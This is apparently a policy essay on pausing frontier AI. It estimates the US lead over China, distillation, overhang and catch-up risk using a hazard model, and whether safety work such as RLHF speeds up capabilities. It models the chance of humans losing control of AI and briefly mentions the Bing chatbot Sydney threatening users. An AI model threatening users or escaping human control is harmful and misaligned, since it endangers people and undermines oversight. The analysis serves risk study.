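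These figures show how long ago American companies were where Chinese companies are now, not how long China would need to reach the present American level by itself. ChinaTalk argues that China would advance more slowly without an American leader. It compares China to a cyclist who can stay close behind another for hours because the rider in front blocks the wind.

### How much China gains by following

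ChinaTalk takes its estimate of distillation's effect from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observed.

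ChinaTalk suggests that fast-following as a whole is probably worth more than 6.5 months. Frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and for simulated tasks that models learn from by trial and error, and suppliers often sell both for much less a few months later. Followers also learn which research ideas work without running the failed experiments themselves, and some steal secrets.

Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that Anthropic had found DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. Anthropic judged these to be attempts at distillation. It is harder to say how much the companies gained.

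Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much distillation helps followers, using published experiments. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), the smaller model scored 62.1% on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, outperformed comparable models while using a sixth as much training data. From such cases, Epoch's Anson Ho concludes that distillation might reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. This fits the Institute for Progress's figure, since if a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, 6.5 months correspond to a fourfold saving.

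The fit is encouraging, but both estimates rely on scarce evidence, including the same experiments with R1. Anything else that helps China, such as smuggled chips or better algorithms, would also make the observed gap shorter than 13 months. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed probably had very mixed effects, and that most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data. If Chinese companies owe their position mainly to their own efficiency, an American pause would slow them much less.

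### What different slowdowns would cost

The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough calculation. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months of lead correspond to four doublings of compute. If each doubling adds the same amount of lead, halving American compute would shorten the lead by 3.25 months. Neither organisation made this finding itself. The calculation assumes that compute will affect capability as it has in the past and that China's compute will stay on its present course.

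Small losses would hardly affect America's AI advantage over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would reduce that advantage by perhaps 1 to 2%. A 2% loss of compute would set America back about three days.

A complete stop is different, because it costs a month of progress for every month that it lasts. The table gives the lead that would remain after several measures, in months, depending on how much China benefits from copying:

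| Measure taken by all American companies | China keeps its present speed | Copying recovers half the distance to the newest public model | China can't copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Half the compute | 3.25 | 4.9 | 9.75 |
| No training for six months | 0.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Releases six months later | 6.5 | 9.5 | 13 |

In the middle column, a six-month pause still leaves a lead of 3.5 months over China. With only its own compute, China would be 13 months behind without the pause and seven months behind with it. Copying halves those gaps to 6.5 and 3.5 months. Because China has less to copy as it gets closer, the six-month pause shortens the lead by only three months.

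Release delays do better because the leader keeps advancing while the follower has only older models to learn from. After an extra delay of six months, China's own efforts would put it seven months behind the newest public model. Copying would halve that gap, leaving China 3.5 months behind the public model and 9.5 months behind American companies' internal models. To customers, America would seem to have lost ground. ChinaTalk is more optimistic and suggests the public gap might not change much, but only if China loses about a month of progress for every month of delay.

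However, a release delay does not protect against accidents inside the companies. It also works only if companies keep the unreleased models secure, because a theft would undo the delay at once. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028, predicts that China will try to steal finished models.

In the invented case from the first section, only one company pauses and its American rival takes over the frontier after three months, so the United States loses less of its lead. If China keeps its present speed, the American lead shrinks from six months to three. If China slows because it has less to copy, and this recovers half of the lost time, the lead shrinks to 4.5 months. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the six-month pause achieves, but China doesn't take the lead in either case.

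China might also speed up. Its companies can't easily do so on their own, because they are short of chips and, according to 80,000 Hours, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The government could fund them, and Ho sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that it is becoming more interested in advanced general AI. But by the same calculation, China would have to quadruple its compute to make up 6.5 months.

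### Where these estimates could go wrong

American companies are already trying to stop distillation, and if they succeed, an American slowdown will no longer deprive China of much. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious requests. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence shows that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data, and OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning in less than 1% of attempts, down from 54%.

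Stopping rivals from distilling American models would make a pause safer, because the United States would start with a longer lead. It would also remove the special advantage of release delays, as the last column of the table shows. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences. A grey market in China resells access to Claude, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Companies also can't simply ban distillation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that many developers use it legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models.

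Followers can innovate too. Chan testified to Congress that DeepSeek and Moonshot had redesigned the mechanism by which models relate different parts of a text, greatly reducing the memory and compute the models need. Ho doubts that such ideas give China an edge over companies with ten times the compute. He argues that testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, that American companies can copy whatever China publishes, and that they probably employ the best researchers. His argument is convincing for an average year but less reassuring about a single breakthrough, which could come from anywhere and would matter more while the leaders were paused.

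The gap can also be smaller than average in the capabilities that matter most for safety. ChinaTalk believes that China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little supervision. This skill is also useful for hacking and AI research. It is hard to hide from distillers because a developer who uses Claude to edit files must be able to see the edits. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on agentic coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure. A later campaign by Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges, targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

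These numbers reflect what Chinese companies wanted to learn, not how well they learned it. Gradient Flow, by contrast, claims that the American lead in coding agents is large and doesn't appear to be closing. It attributes the gap to Chinese companies' chip shortages, which slow each round of improvement, and their over-reliance on distillation. Until someone settles this disagreement, anyone worried about AI-assisted hacking should not assume that America has a seven-month lead.

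The growing role of AI in AI research could make this calculation wrong in either direction. The value of 3.25 months per doubling comes from years in which people did nearly all the research. Companies with more compute can run more AI systems as researchers, so their advantage may soon grow faster than before. In that case, each month of full-speed work would add more to the lead, and a limit on automated research, one of the main proposals for pacing, would give up more of the lead than the table suggests.

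### Whether chip controls slowed China

Doubling China's compute shrinks America's lead as much as halving America's compute does, so chip exports matter to a slowdown. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. Similar restrictions could protect America's lead during a pause if the existing ones have held China back, but could make matters worse if the main effect has been that China learned to do without American technology.

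The best evidence of a delay comes from Chinese executives. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that at a summit in Beijing in January 2026, they named limited compute and American export controls as major obstacles. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who became Tencent's chief AI scientist, expected China to need three to five years to catch up and considered the lack of advanced chipmaking machines the main technical hurdle. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) describes the same mood. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win government support, but they also had reason not to tell investors they were losing, particularly in a week when two Chinese AI companies went public. Domestic chips had not solved the problem by then either. In August 2025, the *Financial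 Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and gone back to Nvidia's.

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies kept up only through loopholes and distillation, and that stopping both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the lower end of its range is close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress estimates from compute alone.

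On the other side, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) observes that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a self-reliant chip industry and to get more out of each chip. There are signs of both. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's chips, and the methods that Chan described save the resource that China lacks. However, China had been spending heavily on its own semiconductors since 2014, long before the controls, so the controls didn't create its wish for independence. They did give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

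Both effects can be real because they operate over different periods. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because China can't expand chip production quickly, but is much less certain about the longer run. Export controls are therefore more useful for protecting a slowdown that begins soon than one in the 2030s. Enforcement also matters, since Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips through smugglers. Governments don't always put protecting the lead ahead of commercial gain. President Trump, who refused to slow AI on the grounds that China would catch up, agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China.

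### How China answered the calls for pacing

Chinese reactions to Amodei's September 2026 essay were hostile. Qi (2026) collected several in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article for the *Global Times*, which the Chinese Communist Party runs. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said American companies wanted others to slow down "while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, saw the talk of danger as an excuse for companies whose enormous investments had not given them a decisive advantage. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned that fearmongering and confrontation would hamper global governance of AI.

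The suspicion had some basis, because in the same essay Amodei asked the United States to tighten chip controls on China and crack down on distillation. Those measures make sense for a country trying to keep its lead while it slows down, but they look to its rival like a request to fall further behind. A government that wants China to slow down too may have to decide whether that matters more than keeping its lead.

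Chinese scientists gave a more detailed answer on 2 December at a forum in Hong Kong, two days after Amodei and Altman disclosed that their companies had slowed internal work. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the *South China Morning Post*'s report of the discussion, published the next day. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a committee that advises the government on AI. He opposed restricting progress as a whole but accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, not a few powerful executives, to set the pace.

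This is a clear refusal to slow down in general, but there was some common ground. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* notes that much of the discussion concerned AI systems that build their own successors, and Amodei had just proposed a speed limit on that. Gong urged mandatory accident reporting and wanted the two governments to agree on which incidents to report. In June, Premier Li Qiang had warned of "losing control" of technology if regulation failed to keep pace, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

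Public statements are weak evidence of what China would do. A government has little reason to promise restraint before it gets something in return, and experts quoted in a party newspaper are unlikely to contradict official policy. But nobody in these accounts announced that China would speed up because American companies had slowed. A sensible plan would assume that China would continue at whatever speed its chips and access to American models allow, and that a narrow agreement on self-improving systems is more likely than a general one.

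### Two historical precedents

In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov visited a library in Voronezh to look through foreign science journals. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and he wanted to see how other researchers had responded. He found no responses. American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and the leading researchers in the field no longer appeared in them. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

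He was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers that might help Germany, and their silence revealed the subject's importance. An AI company that stops publishing or releasing models could send a similar signal. For several months, observers in Beijing might struggle to tell a laboratory that has paused from one that is racing in secret. This is a particular problem for release delays, because development does continue in private.

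But Flyorov's story doesn't show that restraint provokes a race, because the Americans were hiding an acceleration. His letter may not have changed much either. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on plans for a bomb in 1941. The Soviet government approved only a modest programme in 1942 and made it an overriding priority after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Seeing the bomb work sped up the Soviet programme far more than the silence of the journals did. AI companies are also easier to observe than wartime physicists, because they need large data centres and depend on customers and investors. A company that pauses can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by saying what it has stopped and what it continues.

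The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying case for anyone who expects restraint to spread. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. In 1972, both countries signed a convention that banned developing or possessing them. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and concealed the programme until defectors described it around 1990. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

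The Soviet case shows that a state can sign a ban and then cheat for nearly two decades while its rival complies. Mistrust was part of the reason. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's restraint was sincere, but it didn't persuade them. If an American company or the US government paused AI development, rival countries could easily doubt that pause too.

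The claim that the ban made the Soviet programme bigger is harder to support. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades, and its scientists were eager to use the new techniques of genetic engineering, so it might have expanded the programme anyway. The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that gives up its lead in AI may have no such substitute. Cheating on an AI agreement would also be more tempting, because advanced models have great commercial value and biological weapons do not.

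The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, had no inspections, and a laboratory for deadly bacteria can pass for a vaccine factory. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are harder to disguise, although better algorithms may reduce how much of both is needed. The Soviet case is therefore a strong argument against relying on China's signature alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that other countries can verify.

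## Estimating how fast AI would catch up after a pause

Even if every rival honoured a pause, it would eventually end, and the overhang on Bostrom's list could then let AI leap ahead. How large that leap would be and whether it would increase the danger are separate questions.

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose every frontier company stops training more capable models for a year. Chip factories keep running, and the companies' compute doubles every six months, as it would have anyway. During the pause, they use the new chips to serve customers. Researchers also keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so that by the end of the year the same result takes, say, half the compute. When the pause ends, the companies have four times as much compute and can train twice as efficiently, so they could soon start a training run with eight times the effective compute of their last one.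 Without the pause, they would probably have trained several models in between.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring an overhang by how much leading companies could quickly scale up their training compute if they wanted to and the rules permitted it. The pauses of 2026 were too short to create much overhang. If compute doubles every six months, OpenAI's grew about 4% during its eleven-day stop in September, and Anthropic's would grow about 17% during its six-week delay.

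It is harder to estimate how far unused compute would advance AI. AI Impacts contrasts two simple models of progress. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that resumes training soon returns to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause leaves AI a year behind for good. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't claim to know where. If a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then progress comes mostly from compute and catching up is easy. If it would have been much worse, companies also need the ideas and practice that build up between models, and some of that practice comes only from large training runs, which a pause prevents. AI Impacts doubts that history offers a good parallel, meaning a technology whose main input kept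 growing while an outside limit stopped people from using that input.

The choice of model also affects how much of its lead a company loses by pausing. If progress leaps back to its old path after the pause, the company regains much of its lead, but if progress only resumes at its old rate, the lead stays lost and there is no leap. Someone who argues that a pause would both throw away the lead and cause a dangerous leap is therefore relying on two conflicting models. The tables in the last two sections leave out catch-up, so they may overstate the lost lead.

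A field-wide overhang also requires most of the field to pause. In the invented case, where one company stops for six months, its rivals use their new chips right away. The company returns with twice its former compute, but by then its rivals have advanced the frontier.

### Why a leap needs a sudden end

If a limit on training holds and nobody can get around it, unused chips won't cause a leap in AI progress, no matter how many there are. AI Impacts therefore names two conditions for faster progress later: the limit must end suddenly or fail to restrict training, and progress must be able to return largely to its old path.

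A limit can end suddenly in several ways. It may expire without renewal, or somebody may declare that the condition for ending it has been met. A court may find it illegal. A government may repeal it because attitudes to AI risk have changed, or because a foreign breakthrough has alarmed the public, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957. AI Impacts considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

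Companies might also evade the limit by moving abroad or training in secret, which gets easier as chips accumulate. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level where the leading country stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because its compute has kept growing. The leading country then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to monitor more closely. In this example, after about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. These dates depend on the payoffs Gan assumes for each country, but growing chip stocks would weaken any pause that relies on slow inspections.

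Some slowdowns create no overhang. AI Impacts gives the examples of making compute more expensive and slowing the spread of ideas, neither of which leaves companies with capacity they aren't allowed to use. Chip export controls work similarly. Delaying a release doesn't cause a leap in capabilities inside the company either, but the public may see one when it suddenly gets a much better model than the one it is used to.

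### Danger from having AI and danger from improving it

AI Impacts gives reasons to think that a leap is worse than steady progress. Time for safety work is most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous, and a leap shortens that period. But a leap also shortens the time the world spends living with each dangerous model. Comparing these effects requires separating two sources of danger.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, borrows the distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

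- **State hazard** is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up with every month, because each month gives the model another chance to act against its developers' intentions.
- **Step hazard** is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with every gain in capability, however long the gain takes.

Gan compares state hazard and step hazard to the dangers of climbing a mountain. State hazard is like thin air, which harms climbers every day they spend high up, and step hazard is like the risk of a fall, which depends on how far they climb. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the company keeps using its current model.

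In the model, both are monthly rates. If they add up to a cumulative hazard of *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *e* is about 2.718. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

### The catch-up equation

Gan's equation gives the change in cumulative hazard when a company pauses at capability *F*₀ and then resumes with all the compute it has gained. It assumes that safety research achieves nothing. This is unrealistic, but it isolates the effect of catching up:

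Δ*H* = δ · *h*(*F*₀) − ∫ *h*(*F*) · *m*(*F*) · *C* / (*R*(*F*) + *C*) d*F*

The part before the minus sign is the danger added by waiting, and the part after it is the danger avoided by moving faster afterwards.

- δ is the length of the pause in months, and *h*(*F*₀) is the monthly state hazard of the model that the company keeps using.
- *h*(*F*) is the state hazard at a later capability *F*, and *m*(*F*) is the time a company that never paused would spend there, in months per unit of capability. Multiplied together, they give the state hazard that such a company would accumulate at that level.
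- *R*(*F*) is the research capacity the company would have had at *F* without the pause, and *C* is the capacity it gained during the pause. Since it now reaches *F* with *R* + *C* instead of *R*, it avoids a fraction *C*/(*R* + *C*) of the time there.
- The integral adds up these savings over all levels from *F*₀ to 1, the end of the period.

Step hazard drops out, because the company climbs the same distance with or without the pause.

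In Gan's example, the period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and there is a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI during it. State and step hazard each contribute half. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year.

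Suppose the company pauses for the first twelve months. During the pause, its model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds 12 × 0.00235, or 0.028. If the starting capacity is 1, the company has a capacity of 2 when it resumes, so *C* is 1. At first it works twice as fast as it would have at the same level without the pause, which saves half the time there. At the level it would otherwise have reached in month 12, *R* is 2 and it saves a third of the time. By the end it saves about a quarter. Over all levels, the savings come to 0.201.

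The pause therefore lowers cumulative hazard by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75% to about 70%. The company makes up 6.8 of the 12 months, so it finishes the period 5.2 months late. It makes up most of that time in the first half of the capability range, but the more dangerous second half also shrinks, from 2.9 months to 2.1. The company spends less time with very dangerous models, in return for a longer time with a fairly safe one. If the state hazard were the same at every level, the 5.2 extra months would only add danger.

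Starting the pause later makes the exchange less favourable. By month 12.8, the state hazard of the current model has risen to about 0.022 a month, more than nine times its initial value. Twelve months of waiting then add about 0.27, which is as much as catching up saves. A pause that starts any later raises the risk, and one that starts in month 15 raises the probability of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points.

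This is a problem for the surgical pause, which is meant to start when dangerous AI is close. Catching up afterwards doesn't make up for the danger of waiting that late, so such a pause is worthwhile only if safety researchers achieve enough during it.

### How far to trust the example

Gan's paper is a preprint from November 2026, and its inputs are judgments, not measurements. Gan again takes the 18 months and 75% from the AI Futures Project, this time citing its *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan chose the other inputs for illustration, including the equal split between state and step hazard and the steep rise in danger towards the end. Training compute has indeed doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, but some of that growth came from companies using a larger share of their chips for a single training run, so their total stock of chips may grow more slowly.

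The pattern does not depend on the full-speed probability being as high as 75%. Gan mentions a forecast of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. If the full-speed probability were 25%, the same pause at the start would lower it by 2.7 points, and pausing would still stop helping after month 12.8, because every hazard shrinks in proportion. The pattern also holds if the full-speed period is slower and lasts 36 months. A pause at the start then lowers the probability by 2.3 points, and pausing stops helping after month 30.

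Two other assumptions matter more. Gan counts danger only until the end of the period, reasoning that an AI superior to the best experts, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. If such an AI remained dangerous, reaching it sooner would do less to reduce the danger. In the example, Gan also treats a gain in capability as equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about an overhang disagree with that assumption.

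### If speed makes each step more dangerous

In Gan's model, a company that doubles its speed doubles its step hazard per month but needs half as many months to make the same progress, so the total hazard stays the same. In reality, a faster company may have less time to test each model before using it to build the next. Doubling its speed would then more than double its monthly step hazard. Gan concedes that catching up could add risk in that case but doesn't calculate how much.

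Suppose, in the same formulas, that the step hazard per month grows with the square of speed, while a company that never pauses faces the same danger as before. A company that pauses for twelve months at the start then moves between 1.35 and 2 times as fast at each level as it otherwise would. The extra speed adds 0.287 of step hazard, which is more than the 0.201 it saves in state hazard. Waiting adds another 0.028, so the cumulative hazard rises by 0.114 and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 77.7%.

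A slight departure from proportionality wouldn't reverse the result. The pause breaks even when monthly step hazard grows with speed to the power of about 1.64, so that doubling the speed roughly triples the danger. With a smaller departure from proportionality, the pause still lowers the risk, but by less than 4.7 points. Nobody has measured this power for AI, and it determines whether the catch-up effect raises or lowers the risk. An evaluator should therefore not treat an overhang as a proven harm of pausing, or Gan's 4.7 points as a proven benefit.

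Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner study technological growth in general using the same two kinds of danger, which they call state risk and transition risk. The December 2024 draft of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, argues that speeding up all technology together usually makes an eventual catastrophe less likely. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and a richer society is willing to give up more for safety. The current version (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may well be high.

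The paper also considers the case where danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then raises transition risk, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), so the safest growth rate can be finite. But that rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk, because stopping forever means living with existing dangers forever.

This counts against a permanent halt more than against a temporary pause. A pause followed by catch-up makes growth uneven rather than slower overall. If danger grows with the square of speed, two years at normal speed carry 1 + 1 = 2 units of transition risk, while a year at a standstill and a year at double speed carry 0 + 4 = 4 for the same amount of progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed also concerns an acceleration that helps safety technology as much as everything else. A pause that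 stops the training of stronger models but lets safety research continue would affect the two differently, so we can't tell from their result whether such a pause is good.

### How a pause affects chip purchases

The estimate so far assumes that compute keeps growing as usual during the pause, which is unlikely if the pause is long. AI Impacts points out that progress in AI leads to more progress. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and the prospect of further improvement attracts investors and talented researchers. AI tools also speed up research. A pause interrupts all of this, so AI is less likely to return fully to its earlier path than a simple extrapolation of the number of chips suggests.

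The size of this effect should depend on what investors expect. A data centre operates for years, so a six-month pause with a fixed end barely changes its value, and companies still need more chips if demand for their existing models grows. With an open-ended pause, investors can't tell when the next generation of models will start to earn money, and chipmakers may put off building new factories. Open-ended pauses could build up the largest overhang, but they are also the most likely to discourage the chip purchases that would create it.

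The table applies Gan's formulas to a twelve-month pause at the start of the period, with different rates of compute growth during the pause and normal growth afterwards. Safety research is still assumed to achieve nothing. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in the probability of catastrophe from 75%.

| Compute during the pause | Research speed on resuming | End of period delayed by | If step hazard is proportional to speed | If it grows with the square of speed |
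|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 2 times the old speed | 5.2 months | −4.7 | +2.7 |
| Doubles once | 1.4 times | 8.4 months | −1.9 | +1.1 |
| Doesn't grow | The old speed | 12 months | +0.7 | +0.7 |

If investment in chips falls during a pause, AI makes up less of the lost time afterward. The jump in capability when the pause ends is smaller, and so is its effect on risk, whether good or bad. If companies stop buying chips completely, only the danger of waiting remains, and safety research done during the pause has to offset it. People who want a pause to gain time should therefore welcome a drop in investment. Anyone who cites the overhang as a reason against pausing needs to show that companies would keep buying chips.

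### What to measure

To estimate the supply of chips, an evaluator needs to know how much compute the companies had installed and on order before the pause, and needs updates while it lasts. Chips ordered before the pause was announced can keep arriving for months after investors lose interest. The evaluator should also find out how quickly companies could move chips from serving customers to training, because chips tied up by long customer contracts add little to a leap in the first weeks after the pause ends.

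Algorithmic progress is harder to observe, and Gan's example leaves out any progress made during the pause. One measure is the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score on a fixed test. Repeating this with small models every few months would show whether the compute needed is still falling. If it falls at the usual rate, AI will catch up faster than chip stocks alone suggest. AI Impacts suspects that some improvements only appear, or only pay off, at large scale, and doubts that researchers who can't run large training runs would make much more progress on algorithms instead. A pause that also stops medium-sized experiments should slow algorithmic progress more than the one in the invented case, which allows small experiments.

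The gains from chips and algorithms can then be combined into one number. If compute doubles twice during a pause and better algorithms halve the compute needed for training, companies end the pause with three doublings of effective compute. This is an upper limit on the leap that follows, because it ignores the practice they missed.

The terms for ending the pause determine how much of this capacity companies can use immediately. An evaluator should ask who can lift the limit, whether it would survive a court challenge, and which rules apply the day after it ends. The share of compute that companies may then spend on capability research is especially important. In Gan's example, a company spends half its compute on this research before a twelve-month pause and has four times as many chips afterward. It then needs only an eighth of its compute to resume its old path exactly a year late. If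 the rules held it to that share and raised the share no faster than the old path requires, there would be no leap.

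## Checking whether safety work also speeds up capabilities

The calculations in the last section assumed that safety research achieves nothing during a pause. In practice it may achieve a lot, but if it also makes the next model stronger, the company loses part of the delay it wanted from the pause.

Safety work can speed up AI development in three ways. It can make a model more capable, for example when a method for catching false statements also helps the model catch errors in its own reasoning. It can make a model more useful, and so more profitable, without teaching it anything new. It can also attract investors, who notice a reliable product or a striking demonstration of a dangerous ability. Standard capability tests detect only the first effect.

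### Comparing safety gains with capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externalities" for the spillover from improving a safety metric into general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. They consider the overall effect of greater general capability on safety mixed, because a more intelligent model may cause fewer accidents but do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

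To apply the test, researchers first measure how much a method improves a safety metric, then check whether it also raises scores that correlate with general capability, such as image recognition accuracy. The work passes if safety improves by more than it would have anyway as models got better. More cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged.

Suppose that models usually gain two points on a safety test for every point they gain on a general one. A method that adds five safety points and two general points beats this trend by only one point, since two general points usually come with four safety points. A method that adds three safety points and no general points beats the trend by three, even though it adds fewer safety points in total.

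A method that improves safety a lot and capability a little can pass the test, but it still brings dangerous models closer. People who mainly want models to be safer at each level of capability would welcome such a method, but those who mainly want to delay dangerous models might not.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give training on human preferences as an example of safety work that predictably improves capabilities too. Users prefer smarter models, so a developer who trains a model to satisfy users may also make it more capable in general.

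### The case of human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of a model's answers to the same request and choose the best. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the first model by trial and error until its answers get high scores from the reward model. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a basic way to train AI towards goals that are hard to write down, and as groundwork for harder alignment problems.

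In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The small model had no more knowledge than GPT-3, but it was much better at following instructions. Training with human feedback at first lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. A researcher who used only those tests for the second step would have found no spillover from a method that helped turn language models into a mass-market product. The second step therefore also needs a measure of usefulness, such as which model users choose or how much they would pay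 for it.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT with human feedback. After ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, critics argued that safety researchers had removed an obstacle to selling AI and so hastened the investment that followed. Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that human feedback mattered little for revenue at the time, because imitation (training a model on examples of good answers) worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed the method anyway as it became more valuable. He added that more ambitious alignment proposals needed it as a component, and that researchers could not easily study how basic solutions fail until someone had built them. He also thought that holding the method back would create a kind of overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly.

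Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success was due to human feedback. Christiano gave more credit to the free and convenient chat interface, and to the public's ignorance of how good language models already were. Once they agreed on what counted as investment in AI, their views were closer than they had seemed. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks.

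In the invented case, the six-month pause delays the frontier by three months, or 13 weeks, if rivals keep their speed. By Habryka's estimate, a single product that owed much to safety research could have cancelled most or all of such a delay. By Christiano's estimate, it would have cancelled less than a third of it.

Much of their disagreement was about how well ChatGPT would have worked without human feedback. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, by imitation and its successor, text-davinci-003, with human feedback. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, and the successor may also have had better training data. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023, because he believed Microsoft had trained it without human feedback. Another commenter blamed careless training, since older models without human feedback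 didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did. None of this is a controlled comparison, but human feedback plausibly does more to prevent terrible answers than to improve average ones. A company needs to prevent terrible answers before it can sell a chatbot to the public.

They also disagreed about who would have developed the method otherwise. Christiano expected that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something just as good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and asked for an example from people outside this circle. DeepMind had presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out. But Geoffrey Irving, one of its senior researchers, had worked on human feedback with Christiano at OpenAI, so Sparrow is not an independent case either.

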